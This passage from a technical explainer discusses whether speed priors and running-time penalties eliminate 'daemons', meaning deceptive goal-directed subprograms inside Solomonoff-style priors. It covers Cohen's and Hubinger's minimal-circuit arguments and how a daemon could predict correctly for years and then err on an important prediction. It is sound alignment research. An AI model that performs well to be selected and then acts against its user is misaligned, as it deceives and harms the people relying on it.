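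The defender told nostalgebraist, "you have found the crux", and accepted that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem were definitely singular. The defender thought it was probably regular but wasn't very confident. Nostalgebraist hadn't worked out how the series of approximations behaves.

### Reflective oracles

The defender also pointed to reflective oracles, a formal treatment of self-reference that Christiano had worked on. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle for Turing machines answers questions only about machines that don't consult it, while a reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that toss coins and consult the oracle itself. Given such a program and a number p, it reports whether the program prints a 1 with a probability above p. If the probability is exactly p,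 it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the program would always print a 0, and if it were below, the program would always print a 1, so only exactly one half is consistent. The oracle then answers with a coin toss, and the program prints a 1 half the time. This is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that remains correct when every program acts on it.

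The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described this randomising as the key feature of reflective oracles. Randomising lets agents with access to the oracle reason consistently about other agents with the same access. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) applies the idea to games. It constructs a class of strategies that contains a best response for each player to the rest of the game as that player sees it. It also derives a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

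A sceptic in the thread argued that such an oracle would be of little use to a daemon, because a civilisation that can see a forecast of its own actions can do the opposite. In the example above, the consistent forecast carries no information, and the sceptic suspected that a message sent through the prior would also be essentially random bits. Agents who cooperate with the forecast have a different problem, which is that more than one forecast can be consistent. If a program prints a 1 when the oracle answers yes and a 0 when it answers no, a certain 1, a certain 0 and a coin toss are all consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which will occur.

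The defender replied that narrowing the possible actions to a few fixed points can still provide a lot of information. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, knowing which two provides 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. The sceptic then proposed that the oracle can narrow down an action only as far as the action doesn't depend on the oracle's answer. The defender gave ordinary competition as a counterexample. Suppose two firms can make a product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total amount they sell. Each firm maximizes its profit by subtracting the other's amount from 12 and selling half the result. Their decisions are consistent only if both sell 4. The forecasts are therefore exact, even though each firm's decision depends on its forecast of the other's.

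The sceptic accepted this and asked for a proper mathematical model, which would be difficult to set up for such an unrealistic situation. The thread doesn't contain such a model.

The noisy fixed points arise when someone gains by making a forecast false. Someone who simply applies Solomonoff induction doesn't try to make forecasts false, and agents who want to send a particular message have no reason to contradict a forecast that they will send it. Noise seems more likely among daemons with opposing aims, if each gains by doing what the others didn't foresee.

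Reflective oracles also don't give the agents new abilities. A program can approximate a limit-computable oracle through guesses that eventually settle, but it can't determine when they have settled. Agents in a computable universe would be no more certain of the oracle's answers than a user is of an estimate of the universal prior from below.

Wyeth raised a related difficulty in 2025. Universes like Adversaria may need to coordinate with one another, but they are computable, so they have no oracle for the universal prior and may struggle to reason about each other. The user's reasoning about Adversaria is presumably approximate too. Wyeth added that any robot built to use Solomonoff induction would have to approximate it, and that Christiano's argument may or may not apply to such a robot. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post agreed with most of the objection but preferred to call the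 hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. In the commenter's view, the answer depends on how the user got an uncomputable prior, or what kind of approximation replaced it, and on how much anyone else would care about the user's decisions.

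## Priors that penalise running time

Anyone who has to finish a prediction must drop slow programs or give them less weight. Theorists have proposed several exact rules for this, which trade program length against running time at different rates. The rate can decide which of two programs gets more weight.

Suppose two programs fit the user's data. The slow program is 300 bits long and needs 2^400 steps to print the data, while the fast program is 500 bits long and needs 2^60 steps. Under the universal prior, the slow program has about 10^60 times the weight of the fast one because it is 200 bits shorter. It also takes 2^340 times as many steps, but this doesn't affect its weight.

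### Levin's complexity

The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p, x) over all programs p that print x

Doubling the running time thus carries the same penalty as adding one bit to the program. The slow program's total penalty is 300 + 400 = 700 bits and the fast one's is 500 + 60 = 560, so the fast program is now ahead by 140 bits.

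The logarithm comes from the time needed to find a program by searching. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a version of Levin's search called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. On the four-program machine from the beginning, phase 6 gives the programs 16, 8, 2 and 1 steps, in the same proportions as their weights. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. A program prints the data in phase i if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The fast program therefore first prints the data in phase 560, and the slow one in phase 700.

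### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior S based on the phases of FAST:

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over the programs p that print x in phase i)

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, justifies penalising running time on the grounds that a machine with limited resources generates the data. The strings that no method can compute within t steps should therefore have a combined probability at most proportional to 1/t.

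A procedure called GUESS samples from this prior. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, then sets a limit of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then starts the universal machine with an empty program. Whenever the machine requests a program bit, GUESS tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. It stops when the machine has taken more steps than the current limit.

A program of L bits that takes t steps can finish only if the original budget was at least 2^L × t, which happens with probability about 2^(−L)/t. The coin flips must also spell out the program, which happens with probability 2^(−L). Multiplying the two gives the program a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t, so its length counts twice.

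This changes the comparison in the example. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the slow program's penalty is 600 + 400 = 1,000 bits and the fast program's is 1,000 + 60 = 1,060 bits, so the slow program is ahead by 60 bits. It is 200 bits shorter, which counts as 400 bits and outweighs its 340 extra doublings of running time.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gave the first results on how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute. They also introduced a variant that follows Levin's measure directly:

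S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x) over all programs p that print x

Under this "Kt prior", the fast program has the same 140-bit lead as under Levin's complexity. Filan and colleagues prove that it is a speed prior. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, and programs slower than necessary lose influence as the data grow.

The universal prior lacks that second property, since under it the relative weight of two programs that fit the data never changes. Under a speed prior it can change, because printing more data takes more time. If one program needs n steps to print n bits and another needs n², the slower program's relative weight halves each time the amount of data doubles. But if the slower program is 200 bits shorter, it keeps the greater weight until the user has seen 2^200 bits under the Kt prior, or 2^400 bits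 under Schmidhuber's.

### Fixed limits on length and time

A prior can also limit program length and running time in advance. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the commenter who preferred cut-offs proposed giving equal weight to every N-bit program and running each for at most T steps. The commenter first identified this with AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, but another participant pointed out that AIXI-tl searches for proofs that a policy is good, and that the proposal is closer to Schmidhuber's prior.

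Equal weights still favour short programs, because short programs can be padded. If a program stops reading after L bits, the other N − L bits can be anything, so 2^(N−L) of the 2^N possible programs do the same thing. Their combined weight is 2^(−L). With N = 600, for example, the 500-bit program has 2^100 versions.

The loss bound follows as it did for the universal prior. If an L-bit program within the limits prints the true data, at least a share 2^(−L) of all programs will always fit, so the user's total log-loss never exceeds L bits. The commenter stated the general form, which is that the user loses at most about K bits more than any predictor that runs in less than T steps and has a complexity K below N. The choice of universal machine still makes only a limited difference, though the limits must now leave room for the translator's length and added running time.

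*From SLT to AIT* (Goodfire AI) derives error bounds for a computationally bounded version of Solomonoff induction for predicting labels from inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) fixes the program length to make a speed prior computable in finite time, and notes that the result is then not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

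The table compares the costs of the two programs in bits:

| Prior | Weight of an L-bit program taking t steps | Slow program | Fast program | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−L) | 300 | 500 | Slow, by 200 |
| Kt prior | 2^(−L)/t | 700 | 560 | Fast, by 140 |
| Schmidhuber's prior | About 2^(−2L)/t | 1,000 | 1,060 | Slow, by 60 |
| Limits N = 600, T = 2^100 | 2^(−L) if within limits | Excluded | 500 | Fast |
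| Limits N = 600, T = 2^500 | 2^(−L) if within limits | 300 | 500 | Slow, by 200 |

A penalty on running time therefore doesn't always favour the faster program.

### How well the speed priors predict

Suppose first that a single program prints the true data. Its own weight is a lower limit on the probability that the Kt prior gives the data, so the user's total log-loss on the first n bits is at most

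L + log₂ t(n)

where t(n) is the number of steps the program takes to print them. Suppose that the 500-bit program takes n³ steps to print n bits. When it has printed about a million bits (2^20), it has run for 2^60 steps, and the bound is 560 bits. After about a billion bits it is 590. The universal prior would guarantee 500 however long the data became, but the difference is small. Filan and colleagues conclude that a user of the Kt prior makes only logarithmically many wrong guesses on any fixed sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They prove the same for Schmidhuber's prior, where the bound is 2L + log₂ t(n), or 1,060 bits after a million bits in this example.

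Their main theorem extends the result for the Kt prior to random sources. It requires that a program can compute the source's probabilities in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess. Let A be the total expected loss, over n predictions, of a forecaster who knows the source. The user's expected loss then exceeds A by at most

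2D + 2√(A × D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Take a coin that shows heads three times out of four. A forecaster who knows this always guesses heads and is wrong about 250,000 times in a million tosses. If D is 20, the user of the Kt prior makes at most about 4,500 additional wrong guesses. In general the excess grows at most in proportion to √(n log n), so the average excess per prediction shrinks towards zero.

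For sources of this kind, the Kt prior gives each string at least the source's probability divided by a polynomial, so its excess log-loss grows at most as fast as log n. The same method gives a much weaker bound for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that prints a random string has to contain most of the string's information, and this prior counts the program's length twice, so the source's probability appears squared in the bound. For the coin above, the bound allows an excess log-loss of about 0.81 bits per toss, which doesn't shrink as the tosses continue. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for Schmidhuber's prior on random data, but they leave the question open.

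None of these results helps with sources whose running time grows exponentially with the length of the data. If printing n bits takes 2^n steps, the bound on the loss is L + n bits, which is worse than the n bits a user would lose by giving every bit a probability of one half.

### How long the speed priors take to compute

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy by running FAST for enough phases and adding up the weights of the programs that have printed the data.

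The number of phases this takes depends on how much weight the remaining programs could still have. After k phases of FAST, they can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior, but up to about 2/(k + 1) to the Kt prior, because there are many longer programs and some of them may be fast. Suppose that a string has a probability of 2^(−20) and the user wants to estimate that probability to within 50 per cent. By the paper's formulas, 22 phases are enough for Schmidhuber's prior, but the Kt prior requires about four million. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last.

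| | Schmidhuber's prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses on fixed polynomial-time data | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Excess loss on random polynomial-time data | No useful bound known | Order of √(n log n) |
| Time to compute, any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute along polynomial-time data | Polynomial | Exponential |

These times are upper bounds, but Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can approximate either prior on all strings. If one existed, a program could use it to print, at every step, whichever bit is less likely under the prior. The resulting sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the user should make only logarithmically many wrong guesses on it. This contradicts how the sequence was built, which makes the user guess wrong at every step.

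A similar argument applies to the universal prior. A predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence can't be computable itself. If it were, a program could run it and print the opposite of each guess. Sterkenburg (2026) describes a fundamental conflict between two computability requirements for universal predictors, which Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in a critique of Rudolf Carnap. Penalising running time makes the predictor computable, but it can no longer learn some of the sequences it was supposed to learn, and its predictions still take longer to compute than the sequences it can learn.

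Filan and colleagues compare the Kt prior with a method that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989. In Vovk's method, the user chooses in advance how long a source's program may be and how much time it may take. Prediction then takes only polynomial time, but the method can fail on sources that exceed the chosen limits. The Kt prior covers all polynomial time limits at once, but it is much harder to compute.

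### Theories that are true but slow

The loss bounds concern how running time grows with the data, and their constants depend on the source. A program that runs for 2^400 steps before its first bit and then prints one bit per step counts as fast in this sense. The Kt prior still penalises it by about 400 bits, and most of that penalty accrues before the program has predicted anything.

Whether a faithful simulation of our universe can overcome such a penalty depends on the universe's physics. If the machine had to update each of 10^80 atoms once in each of 10^61 moments, it would take 10^141 steps, which adds about 468 bits under the Kt prior. A fast approximation that loses a thousandth of a bit more per observation than the exact simulation would use up a 468-bit advantage after 468,000 observations. Xu expects an important decision to have a megabyte or more of observations behind it,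 which is much more than that. On these assumptions, the exact simulation would catch up before such a decision.

The penalty is much larger for quantum mechanics. A program that tracks the full quantum state of n two-state particles has to keep up to 2^n numbers, and nobody knows a general way to avoid exponential growth on an ordinary computer. Each particle then adds about one bit to the penalty. For 10^80 particles the penalty is around 10^80 bits, and at the same rate the exact theory would need 10^83 observations to catch up. The loss bound would still hold formally, but its constant would be too large to guarantee anything to an actual user.

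Schmidhuber accepted this consequence and treated it as a prediction about physics. He argued that if our universe's history comes from his prior, large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too much computation. Apparently random events, such as the moment at which a neutron decays, should follow from a short and fast program that nobody has found yet. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far should also be at most 2^(−n).

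These predictions follow from the assumption that whatever computes the universe has limited time. Someone who adopts a speed prior only to get a computable predictor has no independent reason to believe this assumption, but still gets the same predictions.

A fixed time limit is harsher than a logarithmic penalty because a program that exceeds the limit gets zero weight, which no amount of data can raise. A limit of T = 2^400 excludes even the simplified simulation, which takes 10^141 steps. Raising T to 2^500 would admit it, but computing a prediction could then take up to 2^N × 2^500 steps. Any limit low enough to be practical leaves only approximations.

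### What a search among fast programs would find

The commenter on Wyeth's post who proposed the limits was content with this, because the resulting predictor is computable and has a bound on its errors. A critic in the same thread doubted that the remaining programs would be hypotheses in the scientific sense. The critic thought the method works only because it searches an enormous number of programs by brute force until one predicts well. That program might plausibly be a more efficient method of induction with its own sensible prior.

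The proponent answered that such a program shouldn't prevail, because a general predictor that works by running some other program is almost never the shortest way to write that other program. The critic replied that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of predictor do.

Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best direct model of the world takes 5,000 bits, while a general learning program takes 800 and has to learn about the world from the data. The learning program has more weight until its forecasts have lost 4,200 bits. If it loses 5,000 bits in total before it has learned everything, the direct model ends up 800 bits ahead, as the proponent expects. But if the learning program's own prior suits the world better and it loses only 3,000 bits, it stays ahead permanently, by 1,200 bits. The time limit somewhat favours the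 proponent, because the learning program has to do all its learning within T steps.

The critic also disputed the proponent's defence of approximations, arguing that people judge a theory by its own complexity and leave out the approximations they need to work out its consequences. The theory of evolution, for example, amounts to a set of statements about a simulation that would take a great deal of computation. When biologists compare it with a rival, they don't count the complexity of every shortcut used to derive its results. A search limited to fast programs has to count the shortcuts, because it can't run anything else.

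The critic therefore asked why anyone should expect programs that aren't meant to reflect reality to generalise well, or to have no goals of their own. The proponent answered both questions by citing the error bound. The critic replied that the bound limits only the total error, and that a program with goals could stay well within it.

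## Whether daemons survive a penalty on running time

A program with goals may stay within an error bound, but it has to use extra steps to pursue those goals, and a prior can penalize steps. Christiano's daemon has to simulate a whole universe before its inhabitants can predict the user's camera. A program that ran only the inhabitants' final calculation would print the same predictions in a tiny fraction of the steps.

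Suppose the final calculation takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, while the whole daemon takes 2^200. The Kt prior adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so the daemon's penalty is 160 bits larger than the direct program's. The daemon still has more weight if it is more than 160 bits shorter, and most of the dispute is about whether it could be that much shorter.

### A charge on every step

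Cohen proposed a much heavier charge in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). He described an idealised agent that works in episodes and selects the single most probable model of its surroundings for each one. A model is a Turing machine with a limit of ℓ steps per episode, and its prior weight is roughly

2^(−K) × β^ℓ

where K is the complexity of the machine's description and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, each step costs 0.15 bits. Going from one million steps to two million costs one bit under the Kt prior and about 152,000 bits under Cohen's. But because the limit applies to each episode separately, the charge stays the same as the data accumulate. A slow model can therefore still overtake a fast one if it predicts better.

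Cohen had introduced the penalty for other reasons, but he expected it to be "pretty devastating to optimization daemons". He compared algorithm A, which predicts the user's observations, with algorithm B, which simulates aliens who decide to run A, runs A, and at some point works out when to deviate from it. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower and ends up with less weight than A.

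Cohen also thought selecting a single model would help. In a mixture, many weak daemons can add up, and he guessed that a group with even a fiftieth of the weight could take over the world. If only the top model counts, a daemon has to beat every honest program by itself. Christiano didn't see why this should help, since his argument suggests that the simplest model will often be a daemon.

### Short daemons and long predictors

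Wei Dai replied that B may be shorter than A. An algorithm that predicts a human accurately on an ordinary computer could take far more bits to specify than a simple universe whose inhabitants have a reason to invent such an algorithm. Cohen was paying prizes for useful comments and gave this one the largest, $120.

Dai's starting point was that the exponential cost of simulating quantum physics exactly counts heavily against the intended model, while a daemon's universe may have physics that is easy to run. Some invented figures show the effect:

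- Exact physics takes 300 bits and 2^400 steps.
- A direct approximation takes 5,000 bits and 2^40 steps.
- A daemon whose inhabitants discover the same approximation takes 400 bits and 2^200 steps.

Under the universal prior, exact physics is 100 bits ahead of the daemon. Under the Kt prior, which mildly penalizes running time, the totals are 700 bits for exact physics, 5,040 for the approximation and 600 for the daemon, so the daemon is 100 bits ahead.

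The lead may be temporary. At the earlier rate of a thousandth of a bit per observation, exact physics catches up after 100,000 observations, but this would take far longer with a realistic estimate of the running time of quantum simulation.

Raising β doesn't solve the problem. Dai argued that if the penalty is small enough for an exponentially slow simulation to win within a reasonable time, it is also too small for B's extra steps to matter, so program length determines which of A and B gets more weight.

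Cohen first answered that an efficient approximation of quantum physics, if one exists, probably has a concise and elegant mathematical description, which would be shorter than any program that reaches the approximation by way of alien life. Dai doubted that such an approximation exists in general, though he thought there were probably tricks for speeding up the simulation of a human mind. He gave the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that has this goal and solves each problem as it comes up, since a list of all the solutions would be much longer.

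Cohen then suggested that the aliens would in effect be sampling from an improved universal prior, one that takes into account that somebody is using it, and that this prior should have a short description, so a program could use it without any aliens. Dai answered that aliens who want to take over a richer world have to do the equivalent of human physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and also have to choose worlds that they can take over and that are worth taking over. Cohen conceded that Dai might be "more or less right" and that a prior with all these adjustments might take longer to describe than a daemon.

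His remaining argument was that daemons shorter than their honest rivals should also be very slow, so a small enough β would still remove them. He was 75 per cent confident that simulating a universe with life in it causes an egregious slowdown, and 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm on a simulated computer at least doubles its running time.

### Working out an approximation

Christiano generalized the point about length. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast, reasonable approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A speed prior that works as intended has to use N bits to specify the approximation. Scientists inside a program can find the n-bit laws and deduce the approximation from them, so the program's length doesn't include the N bits.

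Christiano accepted that a speed prior also contains programs that do science in order to predict well, at a penalty of n bits plus a constant. But he expected those programs to consist of goal-directed reasoners, which would bring back the original problem. Cohen replied that "do science" must be shorter than "do science, then deviate". He proposed a program that takes the exact laws and searches for the best approximation within a time limit. Christiano objected that a brute-force search would take far too long to have any weight under a speed prior. He asked for a search procedure that wasn't slower or longer than some goal-directed reasoner. Cohen had none to offer but noted that the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to have short descriptions.

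Abram Demski offered an argument against daemons in the speed prior in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), but called it "very fake" and hoped only that it might inspire real mathematics. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so trying all 2^k possible answers adds about k bits, as much as writing a k-bit answer into the program. If intelligence were brute-force search, Christiano's scientists would therefore save no bits by reasoning their way to the answer.

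A commenter on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* gave Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, as a counterexample to Demski's hypothesis. For 1,000 independent equations whose 1,000 unknowns are each 0 or 1, writing the solution into the program takes 1,000 bits, and the running-time penalty for brute force is also 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination needs at most about a billion steps, for a penalty of 30 bits, and its description stays the same length however many equations there are. The commenter thought the hypothesis was more plausible for problems with no known shortcut, but that such problems were probably a bad model of intelligence. If so, Christiano's scientists keep most of their advantage in program length under a logarithmic penalty on running time.

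### How much slower the agents have to be

Cohen argues for a heavier penalty on running time because he claims that B must be noticeably slower than A. His principle is that the more general a system is, the less well it can do any particular task. Agents who run A on a computer inside their universe need many steps of the real machine for each step of A.

Christiano answered that the slowdown could be zero. The program already runs on the universal machine, so its physics only has to contain a flaw that lets the inhabitants write code for that machine and hand control to it, which takes very few additional bits. A then runs as fast as it would without them. Dai pointed out that some universal machines don't allow this, and Cohen explained that his models were separate Turing machines with fixed rules, so their inhabitants would have nothing to hand control to. Christiano also admitted that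 the computation needed to simulate the aliens themselves "probably rules out crazy alien civilizations", but he agreed with Dai that it probably doesn't rule out simpler scientists.

Dai then proposed a program with a reasoner and the most heavily used part of A built in. Suppose A takes a million steps, 99 per cent of them in one inner loop, and the reasoner needs 100 steps to simulate each step of A. Simulating all of A would take 100 million steps. With the inner loop built in, the program needs 990,000 steps for the loop and a million for the rest, or about twice as many as A. The penalty for the extra steps is one bit under the Kt prior, but about 150,000 bits under Cohen's prior with β = 0.9, which is probably more than the reasoner saves in length.

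Cohen replied that building more of A into the program gradually turns it into A plus an instruction to deviate, which is longer than A alone. He asked Dai for a specific inner loop that would avoid the trade-off, but no one in the thread gave one.

### Work done before the clock starts

Christiano also found a way around the penalty. In Cohen's formula, K does not depend on how long it takes to compute a machine's description. So a short program can compute the correct predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and output a machine that stores them in a table. The machine may be enormous, but its K is only the length of a description of the physics plus the bits needed to specify N. During an episode, the machine only has to look up the answer.

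Christiano estimated that simulating the intended physics takes 10^15 steps or more per episode. Even with β = 0.999, the penalty for this is over 10^12 bits. The table is favored unless specifying N takes about that many bits, which can't happen until N exceeds a busy beaver number for programs of 10^12 bits. Until then the penalty would have no effect, and any daemons could do their thinking in the unpenalized part of the computation.

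Cohen accepted the criticism and estimated a one-in-five chance that daemons would dominate his original prior at some finite time, which he thought far too high to ignore. In May 2019 he replaced K with a measure based on the number of states in the Turing machine. The final version of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) penalizes memory instead of time, by a factor of β for each cell a model may use during an episode.

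### Kosoy's three conditions

All these calculations assume that a program containing a daemon has to run. Kosoy's three conditions (a bias towards simplicity, hypotheses about the reasoner's own observations, and enough reasoning power) don't require the program to run, and she adds that the attack can therefore apply to speed priors.

A speed prior still halves a program's weight for every additional bit, so it meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because its programs need an output channel to print the user's observations, and Kosoy expects daemons to have the shorter rule for that channel.

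A penalty on running time can affect only the third condition. But reasoning about simple universes in general takes far fewer steps than running even one of them. A penalty strong enough to prevent such reasoning might also prevent other abstract reasoning that the user needs. Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on a reasoner being too weak, because the protection disappears as the reasoner improves. She expects a robust defence to require changing the second condition instead.

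Another participant found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument, because one can always doubt whether this is the right way to reason. Kosoy answered that this doubt only reflects how little anyone knows about the subject. If the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did, people would find it more convincing.

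### The smallest circuit

In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano wrote that the only good arguments for a time penalty come from the limit in which simplicity doesn't matter at all. He had raised this case a year earlier in *Open question*, which asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of simple logical gates without loops. If a program repeats a calculation a million times, a circuit needs a million copies of the gates to do the same, so the size of a circuit measures how much computation it does, however short its description is.

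This removes the scientists' advantage, because anything that doesn't depend on the input can be worked out beforehand. Their approximation takes N bits to write down, and wiring those bits into a circuit takes far fewer gates than simulating the people who discovered it.

Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could solve the same problem without the daemon's deliberation. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning may be hard to separate from its useful work, in the extreme case because of deliberate encryption. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon's circuit into a smaller one that solves the same problem. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it exists without relying on an efficient way to construct it.

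Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that small circuits can be deceptive if they learn. His argument needs two assumptions:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, meaning one that performs well in order to be selected and may later act against the user.

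Image classification tasks, each with its own training examples, are one such set. A circuit could store a separate solution for every task, but it would need more gates as the number of tasks grows. If each stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks.

Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one large task that begins in a randomly chosen one of them. The smallest circuit that reaches the required average performance on this large task is the same one as before, so it runs the deceptive policy whenever the relevant task comes up.

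The size penalty applies to the whole circuit but not to the policies it finds. The circuit may search fastest by looking for simple policies instead of small or fast ones. Hubinger adds that if real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, fast learning procedures will have to select partly for simplicity. The problem with simplicity priors then returns inside the circuit. He suggests that a penalty that also made the circuit search only for minimal circuits might avoid this, but he leaves open how to design one.

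The construction doesn't show that either assumption is true. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other feature of a circuit. It also never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It proves that a set of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if a single task with one exists. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, and said he had included the story about search to make the assumptions plausible.

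A second commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, but a direct solution would be faster. If a faster program would leave out a daemon's unnecessary reasoning, it should also leave out an unnecessary search and keep only the result. Hubinger answered that storing results becomes impractical when there are many tasks. For example, he would be surprised if anything found the minimum of an arbitrary convex function faster than a general search method such as gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table of results wouldn't work there, but still expected the fastest solution to consist of very good rules of thumb.

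*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* restates the argument that a sharp penalty on running time might "squeeze out" the additional reasoning that deception needs, and the counterargument that, with enough variety in the tasks, simplicity and speed may both favor programs that learn. Hubinger concludes that a time penalty might be part of the solution but can't be all of it.

### The cost of guarding against daemons

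Taylor instead asked whether a perfectly efficient agent would have daemons. In her rocket example from *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, a design works only if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. Only the simulated aliens know such a design. The agent can quickly check the zeros, but it would need about 2^100 attempts to find another working design. The aliens' influence thus depends on work that the agent doesn't have the computing power to repeat.

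In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017), Taylor concluded that such agents would have daemons and spend some of their resources controlling them. She pictured an agent as a tree of subagents with subgoals that can become corrupted at every level. She compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale can't gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that lives as whales do has to spend resources on this protection, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage.

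Better protection could make the agent much slower. If every level of the tree uses 10 per cent more computation for security, including the levels that do the security work, the increases compound. With 10 levels the agent takes 2.6 times as many steps, and with 50 levels 117 times as many. For 50 levels, the Kt prior would add a penalty of about 7 bits. If the agent originally took a million steps, Cohen's prior with β = 0.9 would add nearly 18 million bits, so a steep penalty could also eliminate the programs with the best defences.

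Taylor wasn't sure how realistic the tree is. One commenter thought a well-constructed mind wouldn't develop sophisticated daemons, and noted that the human brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

### How steep the penalty has to be

The three invented programs from Dai's argument show how the outcome changes with the penalty. The costs are in bits:

| Rule | Exact physics | Direct approximation | Daemon | Ahead |
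|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 300 | 5,000 | 400 | Exact physics |
| Kt prior | 700 | 5,040 | 600 | Daemon |
| Limit of 2^250 steps | Excluded | 5,000 | 400 | Daemon |
| Limit of 2^60 steps | Excluded | 5,000 | Excluded | Approximation |
| Cohen's charge, β = 0.9 | About 10^119 | About 10^11 | About 10^59 | Approximation |

The daemon is 4,600 bits shorter than the direct approximation. Under the Kt prior, this difference would offset a slowdown by a factor of 2^4600. Under Cohen's penalty with β = 0.9, it offsets only about 30,000 additional steps per episode. Cohen's penalty therefore removes daemons that simulate a universe, at least once the loophole for earlier work is closed. A hard limit on running time also removes them if it is low enough, but in this example every limit that excludes the daemon also excludes exact physics.

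A heavy penalty also delays useful predictions. A program that tosses coins needs hardly any steps, and at β = 0.9 it stays ahead of the direct approximation until the approximation's log-loss is about 10^11 bits lower, which takes roughly 20 gigabytes of data. Cohen agreed that a very small β would produce random predictions for a long time, and considered this useless but safe. As β rises, the agent sooner adopts models that need more computation. Dai expected that a reasoner written directly into the program might rank highest at some point, well before a simulated civilisation could. He knew of no argument that the agent would become useful before it became unsafe, and one can't find the safe range of β by trial and error if a single error is a disaster.

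Cohen suggested approaching the range from below. The user would keep β safely small but exclude models that take fewer than s steps per episode, then raise s until the predictions were good enough. If every daemon takes at least twice as long as an honest program that predicts equally well, and each increase less than doubles s, the user should reach the honest program first. If building in the right inner loop reduces the difference to 1 per cent, each increase must be less than 1 per cent, and the user would have to know this in advance.

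## What daemons would do to the prior's reliability

If a K-bit program produces the data, the universal prior guarantees the user a total log-loss of at most about K bits. Christiano's argument implies that daemons could control the user's most important predictions. Both can be true, because a daemon can predict correctly for years and then err once, on a prediction that matters.

### How many errors a 500-bit bound allows

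Suppose the intended model has a weight of 2^(−500), a daemon has a weight of 2^(−490), and no other program fits the data. The odds favour the daemon by 1,024 to 1, which does no harm while both programs print the same bits. At an important bit, the daemon then prints a 0 and the intended model prints a 1. The user gives the 1 a probability of 1/1025, or about 0.1 per cent. When the 1 appears, the user incurs a log loss of log₂ 1025 bits, just over 10, and rules out the daemon permanently.

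The intended model's length limits the total loss to 500 bits, so at most about 50 errors of this kind can happen, no matter how much data there is.

Reaching 50 errors would require daemons to hold an absurd share of the prior, because each error has to remove 99.9 per cent of the weight of the programs that still fit the data. After the last error, only the intended model's 2^(−500) remains. The programs that fit the data must therefore have had a combined weight of 2^(−490) before that error, 2^(−480) before the previous one, and 1, the whole of the prior, before the first. Some of these daemons would be only 10 or 20 bits long, which is too short to describe a universe. If all the daemons together start with a weight of 2^(−400), they can cause about ten such errors.

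A user who already has some data can work with a tighter figure. Let D be the combined weight of the programs that fit so far but will go wrong later, and H the combined weight of those that never will. For data without randomness, the user's total loss from now on is

log₂(1 + D/H)

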